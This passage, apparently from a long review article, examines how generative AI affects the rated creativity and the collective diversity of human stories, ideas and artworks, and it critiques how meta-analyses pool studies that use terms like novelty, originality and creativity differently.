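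Ninety-seven people then wrote stories with none, one or up to five of the plots from this pool. By the measure from the original experiment, the average similarity was 90.6 without AI, 90.1 with one plot and 90.2 with up to five, and the differences were well within chance. A second analysis compared pairs of stories and allowed for each story appearing in many pairs. Stories in the one-plot group were significantly less alike than the unaided ones, by 1.07 points, but the five-plot group showed no significant difference. A third analysis, with one average per story, found no significant differences.

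The evidence for a gain in diversity is therefore weak, since only one of three analyses supports it. The evidence against a large loss is stronger, even with only about 32 stories per group. For one plot, the 95% interval in the first analysis runs from about −1.4 to 0.4, which excludes the rise of 0.87 in the original experiment. But nobody in the new experiment received plots from the single prompt, so this compares two experiments with different writers and models. The analysis also covers only diversity, so it doesn't show whether stories based on the personas' plots kept the gain in rated novelty.

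Wan and Kalman also report "greater diversity in descriptive words" in the AI-assisted stories. They counted descriptive words within each story, and the average was 18.3 with AI assistance and 15.9 without it. This count does not measure how similar the stories are to one another. The AI-assisted stories were also about 10% longer, which would account for roughly three-fifths of the difference if descriptive words increased in proportion to length.

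### Asking questions or rewriting the idea

The personas changed what the AI offered. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, instead varied how people worked with it. They asked 486 people to find a new use for car features such as cameras, sensors or lights. One group worked alone and the others used GPT-4.1 in one of four ways:

- **Free chat:** people used an ordinary chatbot as they liked.
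- **Suggestions:** people wrote an idea, and the model offered alternatives and ways to develop it.
- **Questions:** people wrote an idea, the model offered analogies from other fields, and then it asked questions that helped them develop the idea they chose.
- **Rewriting:** people wrote an idea in at most ten words, and the model turned it into a full proposal, which they could edit.

Four people from a car manufacturer's innovation department rated every idea for originality and usefulness. The researchers averaged the two ratings and called the result "idea quality", which is close to what other papers call creativity. They measured diversity as the distance between each idea's embedding and the average embedding of the other ideas in its group.

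| Help from the model | Idea quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.68 | 0.343 |
| Free chat | 2.70 | 0.378 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 |
| Questions | 2.96 | 0.379 |
| Rewriting | 3.11 | 0.309 |

Rewriting and questions both raised quality significantly, but the rewritten ideas were significantly less diverse than those people developed by answering questions. Free chat barely changed quality and produced ideas as diverse as those from questions. Higher ratings therefore don't have to come with lower diversity.

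The quality score doesn't show whether the ideas became more original, more useful or both. In the advertising study by Fu and colleagues, only one of two ratings rose, but their average would have risen too.

The diversity score also has the weakness that irrelevant ideas raise it, because they are far from the relevant ones. Maier and colleagues suggest that free chat may have produced varied ideas partly because some of them didn't keep strictly to the task.

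An additional analysis measured each person's first and final ideas against the average first idea in the group. The score fell by 0.09 from first to final idea with rewriting and rose by 0.07 with questions. The researchers describe these as changes in diversity, but the score could have risen even if the questions had led people with different first ideas to the same unusual security system. The main measure is better evidence that questions preserved diversity, because it compares final ideas with one another.

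In a second experiment, 640 people proposed products to sell to university students for less than £40, and 320 students rated them. Having the model ask questions or rewrite an idea in one step again raised quality. One-step rewriting again produced less diverse ideas than questions, which is the clearest result on diversity across both experiments. The rest of the diversity ranking changed. Suggestions now produced more diverse ideas than one-step rewriting, by a full standard deviation, and questions produced less diverse ideas than free chat. Step-by-step rewriting also raised quality, and its ideas were about as diverse as those from questions.

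The students also rated how likely they would be to buy each product. Rewriting in one step gave the largest gain in quality, but its products averaged 2.24 for purchase intention, compared with 2.34 for people who worked alone and 2.51 for questions. Rated usefulness and willingness to buy are both reasonable measures of value, but choosing one over the other could change which method appears to work best.

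### Where a person joins a writing chain

If rewriting by a model makes work more uniform, the order in which people and models work should matter. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* with stories that passed through six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. A different person or a separate call to GPT-4 Turbo handled each stage. Each condition had up to 29 of these six-stage chains across four writing prompts.

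Readers rated each story's "overall creativity" from 1 to 7. A story's diversity was 1 minus its average similarity to stories from other chains with the same prompt and condition. This comparison is cleaner than the one in the Doshi and Hauser experiment, where the group average mixed stories about the sea, the jungle and other planets.

Stories from all-AI chains averaged 5.10 for creativity and 0.19 for diversity, while stories from all-human chains averaged 4.35 and 0.53. When people took one role in an otherwise all-AI chain, the final stories had a diversity of 0.401 if people revised, 0.358 if they wrote the plan, 0.278 if they wrote the draft and 0.214 if they reviewed. The paper's text once attaches the 0.401 figure to reviewing, evidently by mistake.

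The drafts were about equally diverse whether people had written the plan or the draft itself, but later AI revision reduced diversity by 0.04 when people had written the plan and by 0.076 when they had written the draft. Human reviewers added little diversity because the model controlled how their comments were used, whereas people who revised made the final changes themselves.

Li and colleagues recommend planning as the best role for people, saying it preserved the creativity of all-AI stories while adding diversity. The evidence that it added diversity is much stronger than the evidence that it preserved creativity. Creativity ranged from 4.54 when people revised to 5.33 when they reviewed, but none of the differences between the four roles was significant. With so few chains per role, the study could have missed a fairly large difference.

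Their recommendation also depends on how much someone values diversity, which the experiment can't determine. When the researchers put both scores on a common scale, reviewing came out best with less than about 20% of the weight on diversity, planning with 20% to 50%, and revising with more than 50%.

A draft can add to a group's diversity by straying from the prompt. In one all-human chain, the prompt was about an AI becoming conscious, but the draft was about a young man asleep on a bench. Readers rated its creativity 3.75. The next person brought the story back to the prompt by turning the scene into an AI's first experience of having a body, and the creativity rating rose to 5.75. Some of the diversity that revision removes may therefore not be worth keeping.

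Diversity can also rise without new ideas. The all-AI stories became slightly more diverse with each revision, by 0.024 in total. Another language model classified 44% of the AI's changes as paraphrases. People more often deleted or transformed parts of the story, and these two operations made up about 22% of the changes in the all-human chains. Li and colleagues conclude that the rise was mostly in wording and that the plots stayed the same.

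### What happens as more people use AI?

These experiments compare groups in which everybody or nobody has the same kind of help. In real populations, some people use AI and others don't. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, express the diversity of a mixed population as

diversity = (1 − x)² × D₀ + x² × D₁ + 2x(1 − x) × C

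where x is the share of people who use AI, D₀ is the diversity of unaided work, D₁ is the diversity of AI-assisted work, and C is the average distance between an unaided work and an AI-assisted one. The three terms cover the three kinds of pair: two unaided works, two AI-assisted works, and one of each.

The brick example had D₀ = 0.70, D₁ = 0.42 and C = 0.93. If everyone uses the chatbot, diversity falls from 0.70 to 0.42. But if 30% use it, diversity is

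0.49 × 0.70 + 0.09 × 0.42 + 0.42 × 0.93 = 0.77

which is higher than with no AI at all. With these numbers, the population stays more diverse than an unaided one until about 62% of people use the chatbot. AI can therefore add diversity when few people use it and remove diversity when most do, without any change in the AI.

Nguyen and colleagues collected 50 answers for each combination of task and way of working. Some tasks required a hypothesis, such as why the stars might be disappearing one by one, and others required a story of three to five sentences. The researchers simulated different levels of AI use by mixing answers from the groups, so the results don't show who would choose to use AI or how their choices would affect others.

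To represent people copying one model's output, the researchers generated answers directly, without participants. The diversity of these answers fell steeply as AI use increased. It fell less when people edited the model's draft or the model finished theirs. When the model only supplied ideas and people wrote the answers, hypotheses were slightly more diverse if everyone used AI than if nobody did, while stories were slightly less diverse.

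Using five models and a range of personas increased diversity in most settings. Several of the curves then peaked at partial use, as in the brick example. This fits the Wan and Kalman result, but the models and personas varied together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

Quality generally rose with AI use. A rater scored each answer 1 if it was usable and 0 if not, and this was multiplied by a creativity score from 1 to 3 to give the quality score. Quality therefore includes creativity here, whereas other papers treat quality as one component of creativity.

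The study also partly answers a question that Azad and Baten's test left open, which is whether a model's output without users can help predict the diversity of people's work with it. A formula that used only the level of AI use and the diversity of unaided answers had an average prediction error of 0.031. Adding the diversity of the model's own answers and their distance from human ones reduced the error to 0.022, and adding an estimate of the model's influence on users reduced it to 0.016. The researchers tested these predictions on settings they had left out when fitting the formula, but those settings involved the same two kinds of task.

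### Seeing a few AI ideas among human ones

People also encounter AI ideas without asking for them. *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024) reports a large experiment in which participants saw example answers to the Alternate Uses Task, either from people alone or from both people and AI, before giving their own.

Exposure to AI ideas didn't change the average creativity of participants' ideas, but it made them more diverse. In the story experiment, ratings rose and diversity fell. The story writers requested an AI idea and then built on it, while these participants read AI ideas scattered among human ones. A few unfamiliar examples may widen the range of what people think of, just as a few AI users can make a population's work more varied. This explanation is plausible, but comparing the experiments can't confirm it because their tasks also differed.

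### Working with a person instead of a model

Most of these experiments compare people using AI with people working alone. Clin Lai, Roger Beaty and two colleagues argue that another person is a fairer comparison, because both kinds of partner contribute ideas in words. Their study, *Creative or Uncreative Partner*, assigned people to work with either another person (68 pairs) or GPT-4o (72 pairs). The partners took turns on the Alternate Uses Task and on writing a short story.

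Beaty told McAuliffe (2026, *Q&A*) that human pairs listed about 10 uses per object and human–AI pairs about 12. The AI's ideas averaged about 13 words and people's about three. The human–AI pairs appeared more original at first, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. Without that correction, they would have concluded that AI raised originality when it had mostly produced longer answers.

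Human pairs also produced more varied ideas, and their lead grew as they kept working together. Part of this gap might again come from length, since long answers can get higher similarity scores from an embedding model. The stronger evidence is that people's own ideas, without their partner's, were more varied when the partner was human. Lai suggests that people may have been less engaged when they worked with the AI.

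PsyPost's *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds* describes an experiment that compared human pairs with people using Google or ChatGPT. Human pairs consistently did better at coming up with divergent ideas. Trained judges and an automated scoring system based on a language model both assessed the work.

*Humans Introduce, Models Elaborate* (2026) measured the semantic distance between consecutive turns when two partners took turns writing a story. The average distance was 0.316 when a person wrote with an AI, 0.296 when two AIs wrote together and 0.287 when two people did. The higher human–AI score doesn't contradict the finding that human–AI pairs have less varied ideas, because it compares turns within a story, not one pair's story with another's. Switching between a person's style and a model's could increase the distance even if every human–AI pair wrote the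 same plot.

### Novelty among digital artists

None of the experiments so far tested whether AI helps people make things that are new compared with earlier work. Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025) studied this in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* by comparing artists who adopted text-to-image tools with similar artists who didn't. Their data came from 31,076 people who posted digital art on an online platform between August 2021 and December 2023.

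The researchers were interested in the subject of each picture rather than its style, so they had a model write a short description of every artwork and turned the description into an embedding. They then reduced each embedding to five dimensions. They began with 21,384 descriptions of paintings and added the artists' works over time.

They then found the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. They counted works at its corners as novel, or "H-creative", Boden's term for historically new.

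This measure is better described as distance to the edge of the shape formed by a group's past subjects than as historical novelty. A picture that combines two familiar subjects for the first time may fall inside the shape, where it doesn't count as novel. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this, and give Picasso's combination of Western and African art as an example of valuable work that the measure could miss. They also built separate shapes for artists with and without AI, so an AI user's picture could count as novel even if an artist in the other group had already made one like it.

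Artists who used AI contributed about 2.2% more of these outermost works than similar artists who didn't, but they also made far more pictures. When the researchers randomly removed about 48% of the AI users' works so that both groups had the same output, the AI users contributed 2.1% fewer outermost works. The researchers call the benefit of making more pictures the productivity effect, and the lower rate at equal output the dilution effect.

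Comparing groups at equal output is important for this measure because new works are less likely to fall outside the existing shape as more accumulate. The number of novel works per picture would therefore tend to fall even if artists kept working in the same way, so dividing novel works by total works would make any more productive group look less novel.

Among artists who adopted AI tools, the top 10% of contributors made nearly 35% of the outermost works before the tools appeared and about 23% by the end of 2023. More people were therefore contributing such works, but the artworks as a whole had not necessarily become more varied.

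Unlike the experiments, this study didn't assign anyone to use AI. The researchers matched artists on characteristics such as their previous output, and the two groups had similar results before the tools came out. Artists who chose to adopt AI may still have differed from the others in ways the data didn't capture, so the estimates are weaker evidence of cause and effect.

### Which findings hold across measures?

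The table sorts the main results by what the researchers measured. "Open" means raters used their own standard and had no set of works to compare with.

| Study and its term | Object | Judge | Reference set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi and Hauser, novelty | One story | Lay readers | Open | Higher with AI ideas |
| Doshi and Hauser, collective diversity | A group's stories | Embeddings | Other stories in the group | Lower with AI ideas |
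| Wan and Kalman, diversity | A group's stories | Embeddings | Other stories in the group | No clear change with varied personas |
| Maier and colleagues, idea quality | One idea | Industry experts or students | Open | Higher with questions or rewriting |
| Maier and colleagues, idea diversity | A group's ideas | Embeddings | Other ideas in the group | Lower with one-step rewriting than with questions |
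| Li and colleagues, overall creativity | One story | Lay readers | Open | Higher for all-AI than all-human stories |
| Li and colleagues, diversity | Stories on one prompt | Embeddings | Other stories on that prompt in the condition | Lower for all-AI stories; partly restored by human planning or revising |
| Nguyen and colleagues, quality | One answer | Lay raters | Open | Generally higher as AI use rises |
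| Nguyen and colleagues, collective diversity | A mixed population's answers | Embeddings | All answers to the task | Usually lower at full use of one model |
| *Creative or Uncreative Partner*, diversity | Ideas from all pairs of one kind | Semantic distance | Other ideas from the same kind of pair | Lower with an AI partner than a human one |
| *Humans Introduce, Models Elaborate*, semantic distance | Turns within one story | Semantic distance | The previous turn | Highest for human–AI pairs |
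| Zhou and colleagues, H-creativity | One picture's subject | Embeddings and a convex hull | Earlier paintings and the group's own works | More in total, fewer at equal output |

The most consistent finding is that work becomes more alike when many people use the same model in the same way and the model writes much of the final text. Experiments have found this for stories, hypotheses and practical ideas, using several formulas and embedding models. None of them asked people whether the groups of works seemed alike, so it isn't yet known whether human judges would find the same effect. Measures of wording and measures based on embeddings can also give different results, as they did for the final stories in the experiments by Jo and Raghavan.

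AI assistance often raises the ratings of single works, but the gain depends on the circumstances. Lay readers and industry experts both rated some AI-assisted work higher on what researchers variously called novelty, creativity or quality. Free chat, suggestions and passive exposure to AI ideas produced no clear gain, and the apparent gain in originality from an AI partner disappeared when researchers corrected for length.

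Higher ratings don't require a loss of diversity. In both experiments by Maier and colleagues, questions from the model raised quality while keeping ideas more diverse than one-step rewriting did. Only the study of digital artists measured novelty compared with earlier work, and the direction of its result depends on whether the AI users get credit for making more pictures, so there is no settled finding to compare across measures.

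## Can results be pooled when studies use the words differently?

Several teams have gone beyond comparing experiments one by one and averaged many of them in a meta-analysis. One study may rate stories from 1 to 9 and another may score ideas by embedding distance, so the analyst first converts every result to a common scale, usually Hedges' g:

g = J × (mean with AI − mean without AI) / standard deviation

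The standard deviation measures how much scores vary within the two groups, and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects an upward bias in small samples. A g of 0.5 means that the AI-assisted works scored half a standard deviation higher on average. The analyst then averages the g values, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. The formula removes each scale's units, but the average is still hard to interpret unless all the scales measure the same construct.

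Even when studies measure the same construct, g depends on how they measure it. Suppose stories differ in novelty with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, each reader's marks add random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, and AI raises novelty by 0.25 points. With one reader per story, g is 0.22. For the same stories, averaging the marks of twelve readers cancels much of the error, which reduces the standard deviation of the scores and raises g to 0.43.

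### Three averages from 28 studies

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 127 effect sizes from 28 studies with 8,214 participants. About half of the effect sizes involved GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which current models far surpass.

| Comparison | Effects | Studies | Participants | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity, AI against people | 100 | 21 | 4,582 | −0.05 | −0.26 to 0.16 |
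| Creativity, people with AI against people alone | 21 | 12 | 2,798 | 0.27 | 0.02 to 0.53 |
| Diversity, people with AI against people alone | 6 | 4 | 1,017 | −0.86 | −1.33 to −0.40 |

For creativity, Holzner and colleagues took one measure from each experiment. They preferred an overall creativity score, then originality or novelty, and used something else only if a study had none of these. They also preferred experts' ratings to authors' ratings of their own work. This rule drops usefulness whenever a study reports novelty but no overall score. For example, the creativity pool includes the rise in novelty from Doshi and Hauser but not the rise in usefulness.

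The review pools 21 effects for people with AI. It codes 14 as expert ratings, five as ratings by other people, one as a self-assessment and one as rule-based. But two of the 14 come from Doshi and Hauser, whose raters were ordinary readers. One of the 21 effects is a flexibility score, which reflects the range of a person's ideas rather than how creative each idea is.

Effects also vary widely between experiments, which the averages don't show. For people with AI, the estimated standard deviation of the true effects is 0.57, twice the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, AI lowers scores in about a third of experiments like these.

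The pooled result for AI against people depends heavily on the mix of tasks. AI did better than people on the Alternate Uses Task (g = 0.86) and worse at creative writing (g = −0.72). If 80% of the results came from the Alternate Uses Task and 20% from creative writing, the average would be 0.54. With those shares reversed, it would be −0.40. A statistical correction for missing studies, which added 24 hypothetical effects to balance a lopsided set, raised the average from −0.05 to 0.36. The set could be lopsided because some studies went unpublished or because small and large studies used different tasks, so it isn't clear which average is closer to the truth.

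### Do the labels make no difference?

Holzner and colleagues also compared results labelled creativity, originality and novelty, and found no substantial difference. They suggest this may be because the concepts overlap and people often use the words interchangeably. They report the comparison only in a footnote, without figures.

The review's table lists 21 effects for people with AI, including 12 for creativity, seven for novelty and none for originality. Because the effects vary so much, the difference between the averages for creativity and novelty would have a margin of error of about ±0.55, twice the size of the pooled effect. Even if AI raised novelty by half a standard deviation more than creativity, this comparison would probably miss it, so finding no difference would be weak evidence that the two effects are the same.

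The pool of studies comparing AI with people is larger, but 52 of its 100 effects come from one paper, by Luning Sun and colleagues. They used scales for novelty and originality, and their paper accounts for 52 of the 63 effects with either label. Comparing those labels with "creativity" therefore mostly means comparing one paper's tasks, raters and participants with everyone else's. Holzner and colleagues point out that no single effect carries more than 1.1% of the weight, but this paper's effects together carry about half.

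The labels are also a poor guide to what researchers measured. Doshi and Hauser's "novelty" index includes ratings of originality, so it would fit under two of the three labels. Sorting by name would misplace two scores in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024). Its "novelty" score is based on how far apart the words within a story are in meaning. Its "semantic diversity" score is a story's average distance from other stories on the same prompt, which is closer to originality.

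Novelty and originality could be different things even if AI had exactly the same effect on both. Children's height and weight, for example, both rise with age and might rise by the same number of standard deviations over a few years, but they are still different quantities.

The claim is more reasonable for ratings alone, because readers who get no further instructions seem to use "novel" and "original" in much the same way. It doesn't extend to usefulness, which Dean and colleagues showed raters can distinguish from novelty, or to computed scores, where changing the reference set can reverse the result.

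### The same stories with three kinds of judge

The study by Ismayilzada and colleagues shows how much the choice of judge can matter. They asked 60 people and 60 language models to write stories of up to five sentences using three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience served as experts. The other judges were 96 lay readers, who rated a subset of the stories, and three language models. The table converts the published averages into approximate standardised differences. Positive numbers mean the AI stories scored higher.

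| Quality | Experts | Lay readers | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | −1.9 | +1.5 | +2.8 |
| Originality | −1.7 | +1.3 | +2.6 |
| Effectiveness | −2.4 | +0.8 | +2.3 |

The size of the difference varied with the quality being rated, but its direction reversed between expert and lay judges. Holzner and colleagues' rule led them to use the expert ratings, so the study counts as strong evidence for human creativity. It would have counted as strong evidence for AI if they had used the lay ratings.

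The experts gave higher creativity ratings to stories that were unlike the others, while the lay readers and language models gave higher ratings to stories with more distinct words. The experts also guessed correctly in 94% of cases whether a person or an AI had written the story, so their opinion of AI writing may have affected their ratings.

### Other meta-analyses of creativity

*Has AI Surpassed Humans in Creative Idea Generation?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2025) pooled 115 effects from 17 studies comparing AI with people. The average slightly favoured AI but was not statistically significant, much like the result from Holzner and colleagues. AI ideas appeared more original only because of a few studies with very large effects.

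The two reviews disagree about details. Holzner and colleagues found an advantage for GPT-4 (g = 0.50) and signs that some studies were missing. De Rooij and Biskjaer found no significant difference between people and any particular GPT model. In *Generative AI has not (yet?) surpassed humans in creative idea generation*, Biskjaer and de Rooij (2025) add that the studies date from January 2022 to January 2025 and that several tests showed no publication bias.

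*Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement* pooled 141 effects from 44 studies and found a g of 0.54 for people with AI, twice the 0.27 found by Holzner and colleagues. The 95% intervals (0.27 to 0.81 and 0.02 to 0.53) overlap widely, so chance could explain the difference. *Uneven Gains* also reports possible publication bias, which would make its estimate too high. Both reviews found larger gains for people without expertise.

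Who rates the creativity might also contribute to such differences. *Can Generative AI influence creativity?*, a meta-analysis of 12 experiments with students, reports a significant and moderately strong effect in studies that used self-report measures. Yet in Doshi and Hauser's experiment, the writers' ratings of their own stories showed no such effect. In self-reports, students may be rating how creative they feel instead of how creative a particular work is, and the two ratings could differ.

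### Why do two estimates of homogenisation differ?

De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, pooled 61 effects on homogenisation from 19 studies and describe the average effect as small. A conference paper on the same evidence, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports it as d = 0.334. Cohen's d is almost the same as Hedges' g. A positive value here means more similarity, so the result corresponds to about −0.33 for diversity. This is less than half the size of the −0.86 from Holzner and colleagues.

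The choice of studies explains part of the gap. One of the six effects in the smaller pool is an outlier, and leaving it out changes the average from −0.86 to −0.66, which closes about two-fifths of the gap. The two averages imply that the outlier was about −1.9.

The six pooled effects also include one that doesn't belong. It comes from the story study by Ismayilzada and colleagues, which compared people's stories with stories that language models wrote alone, so nobody in it wrote with AI. The review's averages for different groups of participants suggest that the outlier is either this effect or one from a study of research proposals.

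Six effects are also too few for a precise average. A standard adjustment for so few effects would widen the 95% interval to about −1.47 to −0.25, which includes −0.33. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because the two effects from Doshi and Hauser share an unaided group and so are not independent. De Rooij and Biskjaer used a three-level model, which allows for several effects from one study by separating variation within studies from variation between them.

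The two reviews also included studies with different designs. Holzner and colleagues required different people in each condition, which rules out studies such as *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models* (2024), in which 36 people each did half their tasks with ChatGPT and half with a creativity tool that didn't use AI. De Rooij and Biskjaer also examined real-world comparisons, such as essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common, according to Dolan's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (2026). Some people in the later period presumably didn't use AI, which would make the measured difference smaller.

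Differences in task may matter less. De Rooij and Biskjaer found the strongest homogenisation when people generated ideas for a specific problem, and less in open-ended tasks such as listing uses for an object. The smaller pool has no such open-ended tasks, which could push its average up. But its effects come from adventure stories, other short stories, research proposals and advertising copy (the last from *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, by Zenan Chen and Jason Chan), and several of these are closer to writing than to generating ideas.

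The choice of measure could even change the direction of a result. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues propose that language models make wording more varied but ideas more alike. They tested this on personal statements by 372,793 college applicants. If they are right, pooling measures of wording with measures of ideas would average increases in variety with decreases, and might show little change. De Rooij and Biskjaer's studies used a mixture of embedding distances and human ratings of how varied the meanings were.

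The choice of standard deviation could account for much of the remaining gap. Suppose AI raises the average similarity between stories by 0.02, and the similarities of individual pairs have a standard deviation of 0.06. Dividing the increase by the standard deviation gives an effect of 0.33. Another researcher might first calculate each story's average similarity to the others. These averages vary less than the pairs do. If half of the variation between pairs arises because some stories are more typical than others, the averages have a standard deviation of about 0.03, and the effect becomes about 0.65.

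These two numbers happen to be close to de Rooij and Biskjaer's estimate and to the smaller pool's average without its outlier. The example shows only that a different standard deviation could produce a gap of this size. To find out whether it did, someone would have to check which standard deviation was used to calculate each effect in both pools.

### When is an average useful?

Most experiments on AI and creativity are small, and even Doshi and Hauser had only about a hundred writers per group. Pooling makes estimates more precise and can reveal patterns that no single experiment could. When Holzner and colleagues pooled studies, for example, they found that AI raised laypeople's scores by 0.65 standard deviations but made almost no difference for academic or business participants. Combining results with different labels also makes sense when the labels are unreliable, since two studies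 may have measured nearly the same thing under different names. And an average can establish the direction of an effect even if its size is uncertain. Holzner and colleagues still found a fall in diversity when they left out any one of their six effects, and the larger review found it too.

An average across several constructs doesn't estimate the effect on any one of them. If AI raised novelty by 0.6 and left usefulness unchanged, a pool with equal numbers of novelty and usefulness results would average 0.3. With three novelty results for every usefulness result, the average would be 0.45. Either figure would mislead a company that needed useful ideas. Holzner and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem by keeping diversity separate. If they had pooled it with creativity, the fall in diversity would have cancelled out much of the gain in creativity.

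Pooling is safer when studies assessed the same kind of object, with the same kind of judge and reference set, whatever word they used for the result. Some pools would then be very small, but readers would know what the average measured.

### Scoring the same works in several ways

Pooling can't show whether novelty, originality and creativity are distinct, because each study scored different works. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a design better suited to this question, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Researchers measure several qualities of the same items, each by several methods, and correlate all the scores.

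*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies the design to ergonomics, lists the rules for reading the matrix. Repeated scores for one quality by one method should agree best. Scores for the same quality by different methods should also agree, and more closely than scores for different qualities, even those from the same method.

This table gives invented correlations for novelty and originality, each measured by readers and by a computer, under three possible outcomes:

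| Scores being compared | Distinct constructs | One construct | Method decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same quality, different methods | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Different qualities, same method | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Different qualities, different methods | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.18 |

In the last column, readers give nearly the same marks for novelty and originality, but neither mark closely matches the computed scores. A researcher with only the readers' marks might wrongly conclude from their correlation of 0.85 that novelty and originality are the same thing.

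The story study by Ismayilzada and colleagues comes close to this design, and its results look most like the last column. The ratings for creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness correlated at 0.83 to 0.89 among experts, 0.64 to 0.74 among lay readers and 0.92 to 0.99 among language models. Yet experts and lay readers preferred opposite kinds of story. Part of each high correlation comes from the gap between human and AI stories, because a judge who preferred one kind tended to rate it higher on everything. Calculating the correlations separately for each kind of story would be better.

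A study that could settle the question for AI-assisted work would randomly assign people to write with or without AI on the same prompts. Experts, lay readers and a computer would each score every work for novelty, originality, usefulness and overall creativity, as far as each method allows. Different readers would rate each quality, so that one reader's general impression couldn't affect all four. Readers would be told to judge novelty against earlier published work, and originality against a sample of other participants' answers. The computed scores would use the same two reference sets.

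LLM judges could be another method, but several LLM judges shouldn't count as several independent methods. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses a multitrait-multimethod matrix to study language models' personalities. It relies mainly on human ratings because LLM judges may share biases with the models they rate. *Breaking Homogeneity* also treats its judge's scores as rough rankings and checks them against embeddings and categories.

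LLM judges also disagree with one another, especially about diversity. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), five LLM judges scored the same 950 responses. Their agreement was 0.59 for quality and 0.65 for novelty, where 1 is perfect. When they scored the diversity of 95 sets of ten responses, their agreement was only 0.39.

Diversity needs a separate matrix because it is a property of a set of works, not of a single work. For example, researchers could collect a set of works for each of 40 prompts and correlate different measures of diversity across the sets.

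Scoring the same works on every measure would also test much more precisely whether AI affects novelty and creativity differently. With 200 works per group and a correlation of 0.6 between the two ratings, the margin of error for the difference between the effects would be about ±0.18, compared with about ±0.55 in the pool of separate studies.

### What papers need to report

Researchers could assemble much of this evidence from existing experiments if papers reported enough detail. Holzner and colleagues wrote to the authors of 15 papers for missing statistics or data, and only four supplied enough for them to include the study. For each result, a later analyst needs:

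- the exact question and any definition that raters saw, and what they were told to compare the work with
- who the raters were, how many rated each work and how well they agreed
- the mean and standard deviation for each quality in each group, and the correlations between qualities
- for computed scores, the formula, reference set, embedding model and text lengths
- for diversity, whether the standard deviation describes pairs, works or whole sets
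- the works themselves and every individual rating, with an anonymous code for each author and rater.

If a study with 100 works per group doesn't label its standard errors, and an analyst mistakes them for standard deviations, the effect size g will be ten times too large.

Sharing the works matters most, because other researchers can then score them for qualities that the original study didn't measure. Doshi and Hauser published their data and code, which let Liu and Shu test a correction for similarity scores on the same stories. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a reanalysis in which another team measured the diversity of ideas from an earlier experiment. In a toy-design task, only 6% of the ideas from people using ChatGPT were unique, meaning that they didn't overlap in content with any other idea, compared with 100% of those from people working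 without it.
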